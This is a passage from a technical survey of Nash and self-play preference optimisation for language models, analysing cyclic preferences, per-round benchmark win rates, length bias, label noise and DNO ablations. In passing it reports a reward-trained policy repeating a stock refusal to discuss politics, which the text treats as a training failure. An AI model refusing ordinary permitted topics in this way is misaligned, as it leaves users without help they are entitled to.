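Several methods stop the circling by penalising a policy for moving away from a reference policy that stays fixed throughout training. Each player's payoff becomes its win rate, minus β times its own KL divergence from the reference, plus β times its opponent's. This game has a single equilibrium, and the penalty can make the policies spiral in towards it instead of circling it.

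Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, blends the current policy with the reference before each update by taking a weighted average of their log-probabilities. The blend is both the opponent and the starting point for the multiplicative-weights step. Rosset and colleagues note that the latest policy converges under this rule. According to Wu and colleagues, however, the proof treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for every answer. Drawing whole answers from the blend takes too much computation for real language models, so the practical version blends the two models one token at a time.

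Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) avoids the blend. It lowers the value of answers that the current policy makes much more probable than the reference does, then updates the policy while keeping it close to the current one. INPO trains on differences between two answers, so log Z_t cancels and needs no approximation. With suitable step sizes, the exact version of this update also converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game.

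That equilibrium differs from the original one. If the reference is the example's starting policy and β = 1, the equilibrium is about 0.46 rock, 0.35 paper and 0.19 scissors. Paper beats it 64% of the time, only slightly less than the 65% against the starting policy. With β = 0.1, the strongest reply wins 53% of the time. A strong penalty makes the circling easier to stop but leaves the policy close to where it began.

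Magnetic preference optimisation (Wang et al., 2025) removes this bias in stages. In each stage, the policy approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game and then becomes the reference, or "magnet", for the next stage. In the example with β = 0.1, a second stage would bring the strongest reply's win rate below 52%. SPPO also replaces its reference policy every round, but its opponent remains the old policy throughout the round. In the magnetic method, the opponent changes with the policy within each stage, so the policy cannot gain merely by exploiting an outdated opponent.

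Extragradient methods instead make a trial update, measure each answer's win rate against the trial policy, and use those win rates to update the original policy. In the example, the starting policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is 0.070. An ordinary update raises it to 0.075, while an extragradient update lowers it to 0.065. Zhou, Fazel and Du applied the idea to language models in 2025, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) cites their method for its strong guarantees on the latest policy. Each extragradient update needs a second set of win rates.

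All these results assume that the method can measure the win rates it needs. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the method must learn those rates from the answers it samples. If the reference policy almost never gives an important answer, sampling from the current policy may not find it either. They constructed a case in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/β. With β = 0.01, their formula gives a 95% chance that the gap is still above a fixed size after about 900 million samples. Weakening the penalty to reduce its bias can therefore make learning much harder.

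Unlike SPPO, their alternative, ENPO, trains an additional policy to find opponents in parts of the game that earlier samples covered poorly. It compares this explorer's answers with those of earlier policies, and an extra loss term keeps the main policy stable. ENPO removes the exponential dependence on 1/β.

### Uncertain preferences and taking turns

A policy can be close to equilibrium under the labeller's estimated preferences and still depend on tiny margins in those estimates. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the opponent choose both its answers and the preferences, provided the preferences stay within a KL divergence ρ of the estimates. If ρ is 0.01, the opponent could move one preference from 50% to about 57%, or move several by less. The best policy in this game has a guaranteed minimum payoff for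 every set of preferences within the limit.

Finding that policy exactly is too hard in general, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an easier game that never overstates the guaranteed payoff. Their method's averaged policies converge at the rate 1/√T. The easier game can understate the payoff, and under the conditions of the proof, the upper bound on this error is at least ρ/(4τ), where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. As in INPO, weakening the penalty has a drawback. Here it loosens the bound, which for ρ = 0.01 is at least 0.025 when τ = 0.1 and at least 0.25 when τ = 0.01.

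Pásztor and colleagues instead have two policies move in turn, as in a Stackelberg game. The leader answers the prompt, and the follower receives that answer and writes one intended to beat it. The leader learns to give answers that are hard to improve on. Without KL penalties, the leader does not need to randomise, because the follower sees its answer before responding.

Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Majority preferences then form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The Nash policy gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The Stackelberg leader always gives A, because A wins 40% of comparisons against its strongest rival, while B wins 35% and C wins 25% against theirs.

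Always giving A makes the answers consistent. The Nash policy's variety, which Liu and colleagues regard as a way to preserve minority preferences, can also serve users who would have ranked A last. The follower can serve these users too. If the three groups are of equal size, three independent answers from the Nash policy include a given user's favourite 70% of the time. One answer from the leader and two successive answers from the follower always include it, because they cover the whole cycle. However, the training method's convergence guarantee applies only to averaged policies.

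### Are circular preferences common enough to matter?

Tversky's experiments in 1969 showed that an individual, like a group, can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It is harder to determine how often such cycles occur among answers that a language model would plausibly give.

Liu and colleagues prove that scores can reproduce the direction of every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also show that, with at least three raters, the probability of a cycle among n answers approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. In their model, each rater ranks the answers at random, picking one at a time with probability proportional to its quality weight. The chance that a random rater ranks one answer above another then follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. A reward model could therefore represent the average preferences of a large population, and the cycles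 come from majority votes in a panel of fixed size.

A cycle among mediocre answers is also harmless if a better answer beats them all. But Liu and colleagues show that such a winner becomes unlikely too, with a probability that falls roughly as 1/√n for three raters. Their result assumes a limit on how much the quality weights can differ. This means that even a terrible answer keeps some fixed chance of ranking above an excellent one, which is hard to believe for many prompts.

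Pásztor and colleagues counted cycles directly in a labeller they built. They trained five reward models on human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and used the models' votes to choose between each pair of answers. With 20 answers per prompt, 57% of prompts had at least one cycle. Errors may have created many of these cycles, because the reward models agreed with the human ratings on only 59% to 78% of held-out pairs. Still, random votes would have produced a cycle for practically every prompt, so the 43% without one show a good deal of consistency.

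With this labeller as judge, Nash-MD beat a policy trained by a reward-based method 61% of the time. This result could come from a training failure rather than from cycles, because Pásztor and colleagues also found the reward-based policy repeating a stock refusal to discuss politics.

Other experiments show that models can learn cycles, but not how common cycles are. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced a preference model that can represent cycles and tested it on ones made by switching criteria, for example comparing A with B on honesty and B with C on helpfulness. A labeller's cycles can also be artefacts of the order in which it reads the answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) varied this order when looking for cycles in the choices of Llama 3 models.

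Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give perhaps the best indication of how much circular preferences matter in practice. Their labeller adds a separate term for circular preferences to an ordinary difference in scores. With Gemma-2B as the base model, this improved results on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23%, which is a small gain for a labeller designed around circular preferences. They single out its performance on ties, where several answers are equally good, but ties are not circular preferences.

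None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to have people compare all three pairs among three chatbot answers and count how often their preferences form a cycle. The existing evidence is stronger for cycles in labellers than for cycles in human judgements of chatbot answers. Cycles in the labeller's preferences are enough to make self-play cycle, since training follows those preferences. But if the cycles come from the labeller's mistakes, the Nash equilibrium is a compromise between errors, and people have no particular reason to prefer the answers it produces.

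## How win rates change from round to round

Most papers on these methods report a win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and a few report it after every round. Wu and colleagues did this for SPPO and for their own runs of iterative DPO and IPO, and Chen and colleagues did it for S-SPPO, a modified SPPO. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), which introduced INPO, reports only final scores, as does the company Snorkel AI for the DPO run whose set-up Wu and colleagues copied. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran iterative DPO on a smaller model with some labels deliberately reversed. All these runs stop after three rounds.

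In table cells with two scores, the first is the LC win rate and the second is the raw win rate. Single scores are LC win rates. Length is the average number of characters per answer, before training and after round three.

| Starting model and method | Source | Labeller | Judge and opponent | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, SPPO | Wu and colleagues | PairRM | GPT-4-Turbo | 17.11 / 14.72 | 24.79 / 23.51 | 26.89 / 27.62 | 28.53 / 31.02 | 1,676 to 2,163 |
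| Mistral 7B Instruct, iterative DPO | Wu and colleagues | PairRM | GPT-4-Turbo | 17.11 / 14.72 | 23.81 / 20.44 | 24.23 / 24.46 | 22.30 / 23.39 | 1,676 to 2,189 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, IPO | Wu and colleagues | PairRM | GPT-4-Turbo | 17.11 / 14.72 | 23.78 / 20.77 | 21.08 / 23.38 | 20.06 / 22.47 | 1,676 to 2,760 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Snorkel's DPO | Wu and colleagues | PairRM | GPT-4-Turbo | 17.11 / 14.72 | – | – | 26.39 / 30.22 | 1,676 to 2,736 |
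| Mistral 7B Instruct, S-SPPO | Chen and colleagues | PairRM | GPT-4-Turbo | 17.11 / 14.72 | 24.28 / 25.02 | 28.22 / 31.42 | 30.84 / 35.09 | 1,676 to 2,326 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, SPPO | Wu and colleagues | PairRM | GPT-4-Turbo | 22.92 / 22.57 | 31.73 / 31.74 | 35.15 / 35.98 | 38.77 / 39.85 | 1,899 to 2,066 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, S-SPPO | Chen and colleagues | PairRM | GPT-4-Turbo | 22.92 / 22.57 | 31.33 / 34.72 | 37.07 / 42.07 | 40.95 / 46.52 | 1,899 to 2,287 |
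| Llama 3 8B after imitation only, iterative DPO | *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* | 8B preference model | GPT-4-Turbo | 16.0 | – | – | 28.5 | – |
| Same model, SPPO | *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* | 8B preference model | GPT-4-Turbo | 16.0 | – | – | 32.8 | – |
| Same model, INPO | *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* | 8B preference model | GPT-4-Turbo | 16.0 | – | – | 42.6 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B, iterative DPO | Fu and Xue | UltraRM-13B, 10% of labels reversed | GPT-4.1-nano | – | – | 28.7 | 23.4 | – |

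### Most of the gain comes early

On Mistral, SPPO gains 11.4 LC points in total, 7.7 of them in the first round. On Llama, it gains 15.9, with 8.8 in the first round. S-SPPO makes about half of its total gain in the first round on both models. Iterative DPO and IPO both finish with lower LC win rates than they had after one round.

After that first round, the four methods are hard to tell apart on Mistral, with LC win rates between 23.8 and 24.8. The original Mistral generated all the answers for that round and PairRM labelled them, so the methods had little chance to diverge. From round two, each policy generates its own training answers, so the effects of small differences between the loss functions may build up. By round three, the scores range from 20.1 to 30.8.

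PairRM can also raise Mistral's score without any training. When Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one PairRM ranked highest, the LC win rate rose from 17.1% to 22.5%. After one round of SPPO, the model reaches 24.8% with a single answer per prompt. Much of what the policy learns in that round may be to write in one attempt the kind of answer PairRM would pick from a batch.

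The gains do not shrink consistently after round one. SPPO's LC win rate on Llama rises by 3.4 points in round two and 3.6 in round three. Chen and colleagues later re-evaluated the released SPPO models with a newer configuration of the judge and found gains over the three rounds of 7.4, 6.6 and 2.6 points on Llama, and 10.0, 3.8 and 2.3 on Mistral. The first round brings the largest gain in every case, but three rounds are too few to show where the win rate levels off.

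### Which changes exceed chance

Part of any difference between two scores comes from the choice of benchmark prompts. If every prompt counts as a win or a loss, a win rate p on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a win rate of 25% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, that is 1.5 percentage points. If two such win rates were independent, they would have to differ by about 4.2 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The true threshold is probably a little lower, because all the policies answer the same prompts and tend to do well or badly on the same ones.

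The first-round gains, which range from 6.7 to 8.8 points, all pass. Most of the later steps do not pass individually. Between rounds one and three, SPPO's LC win rate rises by 7.0 points on Llama, which passes, and by 3.7 points on Mistral, which falls just short.

The same caution applies to the declines. Iterative DPO's loss of 1.9 points in round three could easily be due to chance, and IPO's loss of 3.7 points over two rounds is borderline. The gaps between methods in round three are less likely to be due to chance, with SPPO finishing 6.2 points above iterative DPO and 8.5 above IPO.

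### Raw scores and longer answers

Raw win rates usually rise more than LC win rates. With SPPO on Mistral, the raw win rate gains 16.3 points and the LC win rate 11.4. With IPO, the gains are 7.8 and 2.9. In IPO's second round, the raw win rate rises by 2.6 points and the LC win rate falls by 2.7, while the average answer grows from 1,693 to 2,660 characters.

Wu and colleagues print answers from successive rounds to a question about who Roman Brady is in the soap opera *Days of Our Lives*. The original Mistral's answer is about 65 words long. The round-three policy's answer is about 160 words long, lists the actors twice, and adds that the character's storylines involved "romantic relationships and business dealings". In another example, the task is to give a number that encodes how two people in a dialogue are related. Only the round-three policy gives the number, but its long explanation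 contradicts itself.

Snorkel AI warned on its model card that PairRM might share the judge's preference for long answers, and later asked AlpacaEval's developers to adjust scores for length. According to Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024), the adjustment lowered the model's score from 34.9 to 30.0. Both scores are for the version that returned the answer PairRM ranked highest out of 16.

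PairRM is probably not the only cause of the longer answers. When it chose among 16 answers from the original Mistral, its choices averaged 1,529 characters, compared with 1,676 for ordinary answers. When it chose among answers from the SPPO policies, its choices were at most 2.5% longer than usual. The training loss also affects length. With PairRM as labeller in every run, answers after round two averaged about 2,020 characters under SPPO and 2,660 under IPO.

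A further SPPO run supports this. Wu and colleagues chose pairs the same way but estimated each win rate from only the winner and the loser instead of all five answers, which changes the targets in the loss. After three rounds, the answers averaged 1,961 characters instead of 2,163, and the raw win rate was 28.2% instead of 31.0%. The LC win rate was nearly the same, at 28.3% compared with 28.5%.

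### A decline made by reversing labels

Fu and Xue's iterative DPO run shows the steepest fall in the table. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to imitate 10,000 preferred answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The first round of DPO used 12,000 human-labelled pairs. For later rounds, the policy wrote new answers to the training prompts, and the reward model UltraRM-13B scored them. In every round, Fu and Xue swapped the winner and loser in a random 10% of pairs.

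Against answers from GPT-4.1-nano, the LC win rate peaked at 28.7% in round two and fell to 23.4% in round three. The reversed labels probably caused much of this fall. Fu and Xue also measured how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the policy's answers to those of the starting model, with different shares of labels reversed:

| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
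| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |

The win rate rises in every round when the labels are correct. Real labellers also make mistakes, but these are unlikely to be random. A labeller with a consistent bias trains the policy towards the same error in each round, so the effect could be quite different from that of randomly reversed labels.

Fu and Xue attribute the decline partly to over-optimisation, which normally means that the labeller's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. But UltraRM's average score for the policy's answers also fell in round three, from 0.621 to 0.589. It looks more as if training had stopped moving the policy towards answers that UltraRM scores highly, perhaps because of the corrupted pairs.

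To remedy this, they replace the previous round's policy as the reference with an average of the parameters of all the policies so far, and learn the averaging weights from preference pairs. The LC win rate in round three reaches 38.8% with learned weights and 31.6% with equal weights. Since the labels are just as noisy in these runs, the choice of reference policy must affect how much damage the noise does. The choice may matter less with a less noisy labeller. INPO's loss includes a term that pulls the policy towards the original model in every round, and removing it lowered the final LC win rate only from 42.6% to 41.6%.

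### Similar recipes, different scores

Snorkel AI and Wu et al. each ran three rounds of DPO on Mistral with the same labeller, prompts and method of choosing pairs, but Snorkel's model finished 4.1 points higher on length-controlled win rate and 6.8 points higher on raw win rate. SPPO's lead over iterative DPO therefore depends heavily on which DPO run it is compared with. SPPO beats Snorkel's model by 2.1 length-controlled points and 0.8 raw points, differences that could easily be due to chance.

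The IPO results are also less certain. Wu and colleagues report an LC win rate of 25.45% in their text, but the highest IPO figure in their table is 23.78%.

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* independently tested SPPO in new training runs with a different labeller. SPPO beat iterative DPO by 4.3 points when both started from a Llama model trained only by imitation. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scored 24.8%, SPPO reached 39.2% and iterative DPO reached 35.4%. Wu and colleagues also found SPPO ahead, by larger margins.

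INPO did better than both, but its lead over SPPO was 9.8 points from the first starting model and only 2.6 from the second. The paper suggests that Llama 3 8B Instruct had less room to improve because Meta had already trained it on preferences. Tuning may also have helped INPO, since its developers tried five values for its step size but ran SPPO with the settings from the public code. They also chose pairs differently from Wu and colleagues, using a knockout tournament of 11 comparisons to pick the best and worst of the policy's eight answers to each prompt.

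With a reward model as labeller, INPO reached an LC win rate of 37.6% and iterative DPO reached 28.3%. The DPO run follows a recipe from an open-source guide to online RLHF, which reported 31.3% for its own three-round model. The starting model scored 10.2% in the guide and 16.0% in the INPO paper, so DPO gained 21.1 points in the guide's evaluation and 12.3 in the INPO paper's. Because scores for the same model can differ by several points between papers, comparisons are safest between models that one group evaluated in the same way.

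This matters for S-SPPO too. Chen and colleagues designed it to weaken the training signal when PairRM strongly prefers one of two nearly identical answers. A small text-embedding model measures how similar the winner and loser are in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. With S for this similarity and p for the estimated win rate, the new win rate is

½ + (1 − S) × (p − ½)

An answer with a win rate of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 to the other answer gets a new win rate of 0.58. With η = 1000, its target in the SPPO loss drops from +400 to +80. A second term in the loss pushes apart the policy's internal representations of the two answers so that the policy distinguishes them.

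In the table above, S-SPPO finishes 2.3 LC points and 4.1 raw points ahead of SPPO on Mistral, but the SPPO scores come from Wu and colleagues' original evaluation. When Chen and colleagues evaluated both methods with the newer judge configuration, using the released SPPO models, S-SPPO led by 1.2 LC points and 0.8 raw points on Mistral, and by 2.7 LC points and 5.4 raw points on Llama. Only the raw lead on Llama is statistically significant.

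S-SPPO raises Mistral's LC win rate from 17.11% to 30.84%, an increase of about 80%. Chen and colleagues write that S-SPPO doubles this rate, but they start from 14.72%, which is Mistral's raw win rate.

### Losses on other benchmarks

#### MT-Bench

Mistral's average score on MT-Bench drops from 7.51 to 7.21 after the first round of SPPO, then recovers to 7.49 after the second and 7.59 after the third. Under iterative DPO it falls to 7.02 and recovers only to 7.09 by round three. Most of the drop is in the second turn, where the user asks a follow-up question. The second-turn score falls from 7.25 to 6.79 after one round of SPPO and to 6.58 after one round of DPO.

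On Llama, SPPO's first-turn score rises from 8.29 to 8.36 between rounds one and three, while its second-turn score falls from 7.73 to 7.49. Training on prompts without follow-ups could produce this pattern, but neither paper tests that explanation, and Wu and colleagues say they do not know why Mistral's score dipped. S-SPPO avoids the dip on Mistral, scoring 7.55, 7.55 and 7.66. With only 80 questions, small changes mean little. SPPO's overall average on Llama falls from 8.01 to 7.93, a total loss of about 13 points across 160 answers, each scored out of 10.

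#### Mathematics and explicit instructions

GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with known answers, shows a clearer loss. Mistral starts at 41.9%. Iterative DPO lowers this to 40.3%, 40.0% and then 32.3%. In the third round, it solves about 100 fewer of the test's 1,319 problems than in the second, a far larger drop than chance would explain. Snorkel's model scores 36.8%. IPO rises to 43.8% and then falls to 37.5%. SPPO stays above the starting score throughout and ends at 42.7%.

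Wu and colleagues also report an average over GSM8K and five other tests of knowledge and reasoning, which can rise despite such a loss. Snorkel's model averages 66.3, compared with 65.7 for the original Mistral, even though it loses five points on GSM8K. SPPO raises Llama's average from 68.4 to 70.3, but more than half of that gain comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

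It is unclear whether SPPO raises or lowers Llama's accuracy on GSM8K. Wu and colleagues measured a fall from 75.9% to 74.9% over three rounds, but Chen and colleagues tested the released round-three model and found a rise from 76.4% to 78.2%.

The starting model also affects which abilities training harms. In the INPO experiments that started from the Llama model trained only by imitation, iterative DPO, SPPO and INPO all improved scores on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of explicit instructions such as formatting requirements. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, all three methods lowered the IFEval score from 47.6 to between 41.5 and 43.0, while raising the AlpacaEval win rate by 10.6 to 17.0 points over the same three rounds.

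#### Arena-Hard

On Arena-Hard, SPPO raises Mistral's win rate from 12.6% to 18.7%, 20.4% and 23.3% after rounds one, two and three. For Llama, Chen and colleagues measured the released SPPO models at 31.0%, 30.1% and 29.8% after the same rounds, a decline they described as "a severe performance collapse".

The drop is 1.2 points, equivalent to 6 of the 500 queries. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so two independent samples would have to differ by about 5.7 points to be significant at the 5% level. A paired test on the same queries is more sensitive, but even then the drop would be significant only if hardly any verdicts changed. Six wins becoming losses, with no change in the other direction, would be significant, but seven wins becoming losses and one loss becoming a win would not (p = 0.07). Policies at least one training round apart almost certainly differ on more queries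 than that. S-SPPO's rise from 30.0% to 31.5% is just as compatible with chance, and Chen and colleagues report no error bars for either method.

A firmer conclusion is that SPPO's later gains on AlpacaEval did not carry over to Arena-Hard. In Chen and colleagues' evaluation, its LC win rate on AlpacaEval with Llama rose by 9.1 points between rounds one and three. An Arena-Hard gain of that size would very probably have been detectable. The INPO paper reports an Arena-Hard score of 21.2% for the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the first round of SPPO may have added about ten points, while the next two added nothing measurable.

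### What the three-round runs cannot separate

In SPPO, the third-round policy has trained on three times as many prompts as the first-round policy, with about three times as many updates. Wu and colleagues used new prompts each round to avoid overfitting. The later gains could therefore come from the extra prompts, the extra updates, or the fresh answers generated by the updated policy each round. Training the original model for a single round on all 60,000 prompts, using only its own answers, would help test this. If the resulting policy scored the same as the third-round policy, the fresh answers would have contributed little. Neither the SPPO nor the S-SPPO experiments include this comparison.

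In Fu and Xue's runs, the policy answers the same training prompts again in later rounds, so repeated prompts could have contributed to the decline along with the reversed labels.

The labeller, PairRM, also helped select the models in the table. Wu and colleagues used its preferences on held-out prompts to choose the training settings for SPPO, DPO and IPO, and Chen and colleagues chose which checkpoint to carry into the next round in the same way. PairRM ranked each new round of all three methods above the previous one, so selecting by its preferences could not have stopped DPO or IPO before their LC win rates fell. In round three it also ranked IPO above SPPO. A better stopping rule might have improved the results for DPO and IPO, though choosing the stopping point by AlpacaEval score would have biased the results on that benchmark.

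Most of the scores come from one training run each, and the error calculations above account only for variation from the choice of benchmark prompts. Repeating the training with different random samples would add more. The SPPO run with two-answer win-rate estimates is the closest to a repeat, and its LC scores stayed within one point of the original in every round. The two DPO runs on Mistral differed by four points, but they may also have used different training settings.

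Longer runs would help show whether the gains level off, reverse or cycle as they can in rock–paper–scissors. The 20-pass SPPO run in verl does not settle this, because it trained on mathematics problems rather than general chat.

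## Experiments on what repeated rounds and pair selection contribute

Direct Nash optimisation (DNO) has a theorem similar to SPPO's, but in practice it is iterative DPO with a more elaborate way of choosing pairs. Two research groups have trained versions of DNO with one component removed or changed at a time. One DNO run continued for six rounds, twice as many as the SPPO runs.

### How DNO chooses its pairs

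In each round, the policy generates five answers to each prompt, and Rosset and colleagues add a sixth from a teacher model, GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo is also the labeller. It scores all six answers together, giving each up to 6 points on a rubric that covers relevance, correctness, conciseness and similar qualities.

In DNO, a winning answer must score at least 5 points, and the loser must score at least two points less. If the winner comes from the policy, a one-point gap is enough, because the teacher's answers rarely score below 5. DNO trains on every pair that meets these conditions. If three answers score 6 and three score 2, the prompt yields nine pairs, whereas SPPO would take one. To keep the policy from returning to old mistakes, DNO also mixes in up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and up to 15% of those from the round before that, without rescoring them. The update is one pass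 of DPO, with the previous round's policy as the reference.

Keeping only pairs with a large score gap helps to justify DPO's loss. In the exact version of DNO, the policy has to match a probability for each pair, σ(p(w) − p(l)), where p(w) and p(l) are the win rates of the winning and losing responses against the current policy. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this probability never exceeds σ(1), about 0.73, but DPO's loss uses a target of 1. Multiplying the win rates and the strength of the KL penalty by the same constant brings the probability closer to 1 and leaves the ideal update unchanged. But a large constant makes learning less efficient, and close pairs would need the largest constant, so Rosset and colleagues drop them. A gap of two rubric points is only a rough substitute for a gap in win rates.

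The DNO experiments started from Orca-2.5, a version of Mistral 7B trained by imitation. Three rounds of DNO on UltraFeedback raised its LC win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 10.8% to 22.6% and its raw win rate from 7.0% to 25.0%. Ordinary DPO on the answers already in UltraFeedback reached 19.5% LC and 18.2% raw after four passes. It therefore achieved about three-quarters of the LC gain and over 60% of the raw gain without any new answers from the policy. As in some of the runs with PairRM, mathematics got worse, with GSM8K accuracy falling from 63.5% to 54.2% over the three rounds.

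The six-round run used about 100,000 new prompts in each round, from a mixture of public datasets:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC win rate | 10.76 | 8.96 | 14.61 | 21.81 | 22.93 | 32.06 | 33.05 |
| Raw win rate | 6.99 | 10.67 | 16.94 | 26.74 | 29.08 | 34.98 | 34.38 |
| MT-Bench | 6.88 | 6.53 | 7.42 | 7.21 | 7.24 | 6.75 | 6.97 |

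The win rate can keep rising after round three, though in uneven steps. The MT-Bench score peaks in round two and ends close to where it began. As in the SPPO runs, each round also brings new prompts, but a comparison with the smaller run suggests that the number of rounds matters more than the number of prompts in each. By round three, the large run had used about 300,000 prompts and scored 21.8%, while the small run had used 60,000 and scored 22.6%. Rosset and colleagues suspect the same but did not test it thoroughly.

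### An independent re-implementation

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, reimplemented DNO from its published description and tested it on two other models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. The paper appeared in November 2026, but they ran the experiments in the second half of 2024, which explains the choice of models. GPT-4o served as teacher and labeller. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

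The evaluation used AlpacaEval's prompts but with GPT-4o as both judge and opponent, so the scores are not comparable with those in other papers. Two further runs replaced GPT-4o as the labeller with a larger open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for the Llama policy and Mistral Large 2 for the Mistral policy. Each cell below gives the length-controlled (LC) win rate, then the raw win rate. Length is in characters, before training and after round three.

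| Policy | Labeller | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-4o | 31.71 / 35.51 | 39.01 / 43.04 | 41.57 / 44.66 | 45.32 / 48.26 | 2,237 to 3,786 |
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 31.71 / 35.51 | 37.35 / 44.34 | 40.01 / 47.45 | 40.13 / 47.45 | 2,237 to 3,185 |
| Mistral | GPT-4o | 6.77 / 5.47 | 9.94 / 10.64 | 13.62 / 13.45 | 18.44 / 18.53 | 1,375 to 7,506 |
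| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 6.77 / 5.47 | 16.40 / 17.36 | 14.29 / 15.50 | 16.30 / 17.81 | 1,375 to 7,699 |

With GPT-4o as labeller, Llama made just over half of its LC gain in the first round, much as it did under SPPO. Mistral gained more with each round, but its answers became more than five times as long. Tsai and colleagues also compared the policies with an older opponent, GPT-4-0613. Llama's LC win rate against it rose every round, from 49.6% to 70.2%, while Mistral's levelled off at about 38% after round two.

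Ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback's existing answers brought Llama to 37.0% against GPT-4o. One round of DNO scored two points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Against GPT-4-0613, ordinary DPO's LC win rate of 66.4% was higher than DNO's after one or two rounds, and DNO overtook it only in the third round.

GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, scored the candidates, judged the benchmark and supplied the opposing answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model becoming more like GPT-4o, a problem known as preference leakage. This may also partly explain why the trained 8B model outscored Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which reached 41.4% without this training.

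Each configuration also ran only once, and the results were sensitive to tuning. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates, and the choice between them changed the win rate against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points. Their runs of SPPO and online DPO, tuned only with this brief search, scored 31.3% and 29.9%, below the untrained Llama. They draw no conclusion about either method from these runs, which don't support one.

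#### Replacing GPT-4o as labeller

With open-weight labellers, Llama keeps 62% of the LC gain it made with GPT-4o, and Mistral keeps 82%. Both keep 94% of their gain in raw win rate. Against GPT-4-0613, Llama keeps only 45% of its LC gain, while Mistral does slightly better than with GPT-4o.

These figures do not establish that DNO works without a proprietary model, because Tsai and colleagues kept no record of which model wrote the teacher's answers in the open-weight runs. If GPT-4o wrote them, the policies could still learn from its answers, and only the scoring had changed. Mistral's run is also hard to interpret because all of its gain came in round one. The paper reports the same average length, 5,365 characters, for round two of both Mistral runs, which looks like a copying error.

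A full run with GPT-4o took about 126,000 calls, roughly half for the teacher's answers and half for the scores. Generating, scoring and training over three rounds took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs.

### Taking DNO apart

For the next experiments, Tsai and colleagues trained Llama for three rounds with GPT-4o as labeller, using a slightly different configuration from the main run. Win rates are measured against GPT-4o.

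| Version | LC | Raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNO | 43.90 | 41.77 | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 36.97 | 40.91 | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always wins | 35.17 | 41.99 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's answer wins on score | 37.98 | 38.62 | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.00 | 41.61 | 2,489 |
| Full DNO after imitation training | 44.92 | 45.14 | 4,342 |

Removing the teacher's answers lowers the score by 6.9 LC points. Removing the pairs from earlier rounds lowers it by 8.9, but that run started from a model with extra imitation training. Compared with the run in the last row, which has the same starting point, the drop is 9.9 points. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a policy that no longer sees old pairs may return to behaviour that training had already penalised, but they did not check the answers for such behaviour.

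In the third row, every answer from the policy counts as a loser, as in SPIN. This labelling becomes less accurate as the policy improves. In the first round of the main Llama run, GPT-4o's scores produced 25,093 pairs in which the teacher's answer beat the policy's and 2,373 in which the policy's answer won. By round three the counts were 6,057 and 7,602. The one-point gap used for the policy's wins inflates the second figure, but the policy's average score had also risen from 3.28 to 4.52, above the teacher's 4.26. The teacher's average had fallen from 4.86, although its answers were written in advance. The prompts in round three may have been harder, or GPT-4o may have given the teacher's answers lower scores when the answers beside them were better.

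Rosset and colleagues had tested the same two restrictions on Orca-2.5. The LC win rate was 16.2% when the teacher's response was always labelled the winner, 21.6% when it also had to score higher, and 22.6% for full DNO. The order is the same, although the last two results are too close to tell apart.

#### An effect of the length adjustment?

The raw win rates show almost none of these losses. Removing the teacher's answers lowers the raw win rate by 0.9 points. Removing the earlier pairs lowers it by 0.2 points, or by 3.5 in the matched comparison. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that full DNO's advantage depends on the length adjustment, which they had not checked on answers this long.

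In the full run, the length adjustment raises the win rate even though the answers are unusually long. One possible reason is runaway text, since about 5% of the answers in the main Llama run reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit. If such answers usually lose, the regression can attribute the losses to length and adjust the score upwards. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the adjustment also raises the score of a run whose answers average only 2,700 characters.

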